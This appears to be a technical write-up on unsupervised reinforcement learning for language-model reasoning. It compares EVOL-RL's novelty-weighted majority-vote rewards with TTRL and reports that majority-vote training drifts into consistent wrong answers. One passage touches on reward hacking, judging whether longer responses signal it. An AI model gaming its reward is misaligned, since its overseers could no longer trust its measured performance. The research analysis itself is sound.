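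To compute the novelty $\tilde u_i$, the method embeds each response's reasoning. It measures the response's mean similarity to others on the same side of the vote and its similarity to the closest response in the whole group, then subtracts the average of the two from 1. If the similarities are 0.8 and 0.95, the response scores 0.125. The method then rescales the scores on each side of the vote to run from 0 for the least novel response to 1 for the most novel.

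Suppose three of five rollouts answer 12, with rescaled novelty scores of 0, 0.4 and 1, and two answer 15, with scores of 0 and 1. In the same order, their rewards are 0.5, 0.7, 1, −1 and −0.5, and their advantages are 0.47, 0.74, 1.13, −1.50 and −0.84. Minority responses can still earn a bonus, but it is limited so that every majority response earns at least 1 more than any minority response. Because the novelty scores are rescaled, tiny differences in similarity can have as much effect as large ones, as they can in an all-correct group under GRPO.

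EVOL-RL also includes an entropy bonus and looser clipping. The table shows Qwen3-4B-Base's scores on AIME 2025 after training with parts of the method removed, on either of two other problem sets. Each cell gives pass@1 and pass@16 in percent.

| Method | Trained on MATH-500 | Trained on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 5.5 / 30.0 | 5.5 / 30.0 |
| Majority vote alone (TTRL) | 7.2 / 29.9 | 4.6 / 18.5 |
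| EVOL-RL without novelty | 11.1 / 34.8 | 15.9 / 37.4 |
| EVOL-RL without the entropy bonus | 14.7 / 34.3 | 6.6 / 27.8 |
| EVOL-RL without looser clipping | 11.4 / 31.3 | 8.1 / 31.1 |
| EVOL-RL | 16.1 / 41.9 | 17.1 / 42.0 |

EVOL-RL clearly beats TTRL, which uses majority voting alone, but novelty explains only part of the difference. After training on AIME 2024, EVOL-RL's pass@1 was 12.5 points higher than TTRL's, and this lead shrank by only 1.2 points when Zhou and colleagues removed the novelty score. After training on MATH-500, the lead was 8.9 points, and removing the novelty score reduced it by 5.0. Novelty's contribution to pass@16 was more consistent, at 7.1 points in one case and 4.6 in the other.

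Zhou and colleagues also measured how often at least one minority answer was right when the majority answer was wrong. Between steps 40 and 105 of training on MATH-500, this share fell from 45.1% to 38.3% with TTRL but rose from 45.3% to 55.5% with EVOL-RL. The comparison isn't exact, because the two models were wrong about different problems by then, but it suggests that EVOL-RL preserves some correct minority answers even while training discourages them.

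Correct solutions also became more varied, as judged by a language model. In pairs of correct solutions to the same AIME 2024 problem, the reported rate of different approaches rose from 11.1% before training to 22.2% after. There were only 25 such pairs before training and 51 after, so the rates are uncertain.

When a real verifier replaced the majority vote, the full combination, including the entropy bonus and looser clipping, improved pass@16 over ordinary GRPO by 12.7 points on AIME 2024 and 9.0 points on AIME 2025. If this version also kept the bonus for wrong answers, the result would further suggest that rewarding novelty in wrong answers doesn't have to ruin training, contrary to DIVER's ablation. EVOL-RL's responses also grew longer after an early decline in length, but accuracy on new problems rose as they did, so longer responses aren't always a sign of reward hacking.

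A majority vote can be wrong much more systematically than a verifier. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) shows that rewarding the majority answer makes it more common whether or not it is right. With a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, the ideal update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. If $\beta$ is 1 and the answer starts with a probability of 40%, three such updates raise it to 64%, 83% and then 93%. Real updates also raise it, but by less.

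He, Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the DAPO-17K problems using only majority votes instead of real answers. At first, accuracy on three competition benchmarks matched or exceeded that of a run with real answers. Later, the model's outputs agreed with each other more and more while its accuracy fell. They then varied the temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of rollouts across five methods that base the reward on the model's own outputs. Nearly every setting eventually failed, and even the most stable ones lasted only about 1,000 steps.

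In another test, they trained the model separately on each of 25 problems, using its own certainty as the reward. The model's most likely answer switched between right and wrong on only three problems. On the other 22, training simply made the model more confident in the answer that was already most likely.

Over 600 steps of majority-vote training, runs with 32 or 128 problems remained stable, but in runs with 512 or more, the model learned to give consistent wrong answers. He, Zuo and colleagues suspect that training on a small set changes the policy only locally, while a large set changes its behaviour more broadly.

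EVOL-RL's novelty score can't directly overturn a wrong majority. If 15 is the right answer in the five-rollout example, the two correct responses still have advantages of −1.50 and −0.84. The entropy bonus and the smaller penalty for novel minority answers may slow the decline, and correct minority answers had become more available by step 105. But step 105 is early, given that the most stable runs of He, Zuo and colleagues lasted 1,000 steps. One of EVOL-RL's training sets, AIME 2024, also has only 30 problems. A run of several thousand steps on a large set of problems would show whether EVOL-RL prevents the collapse or only delays it.
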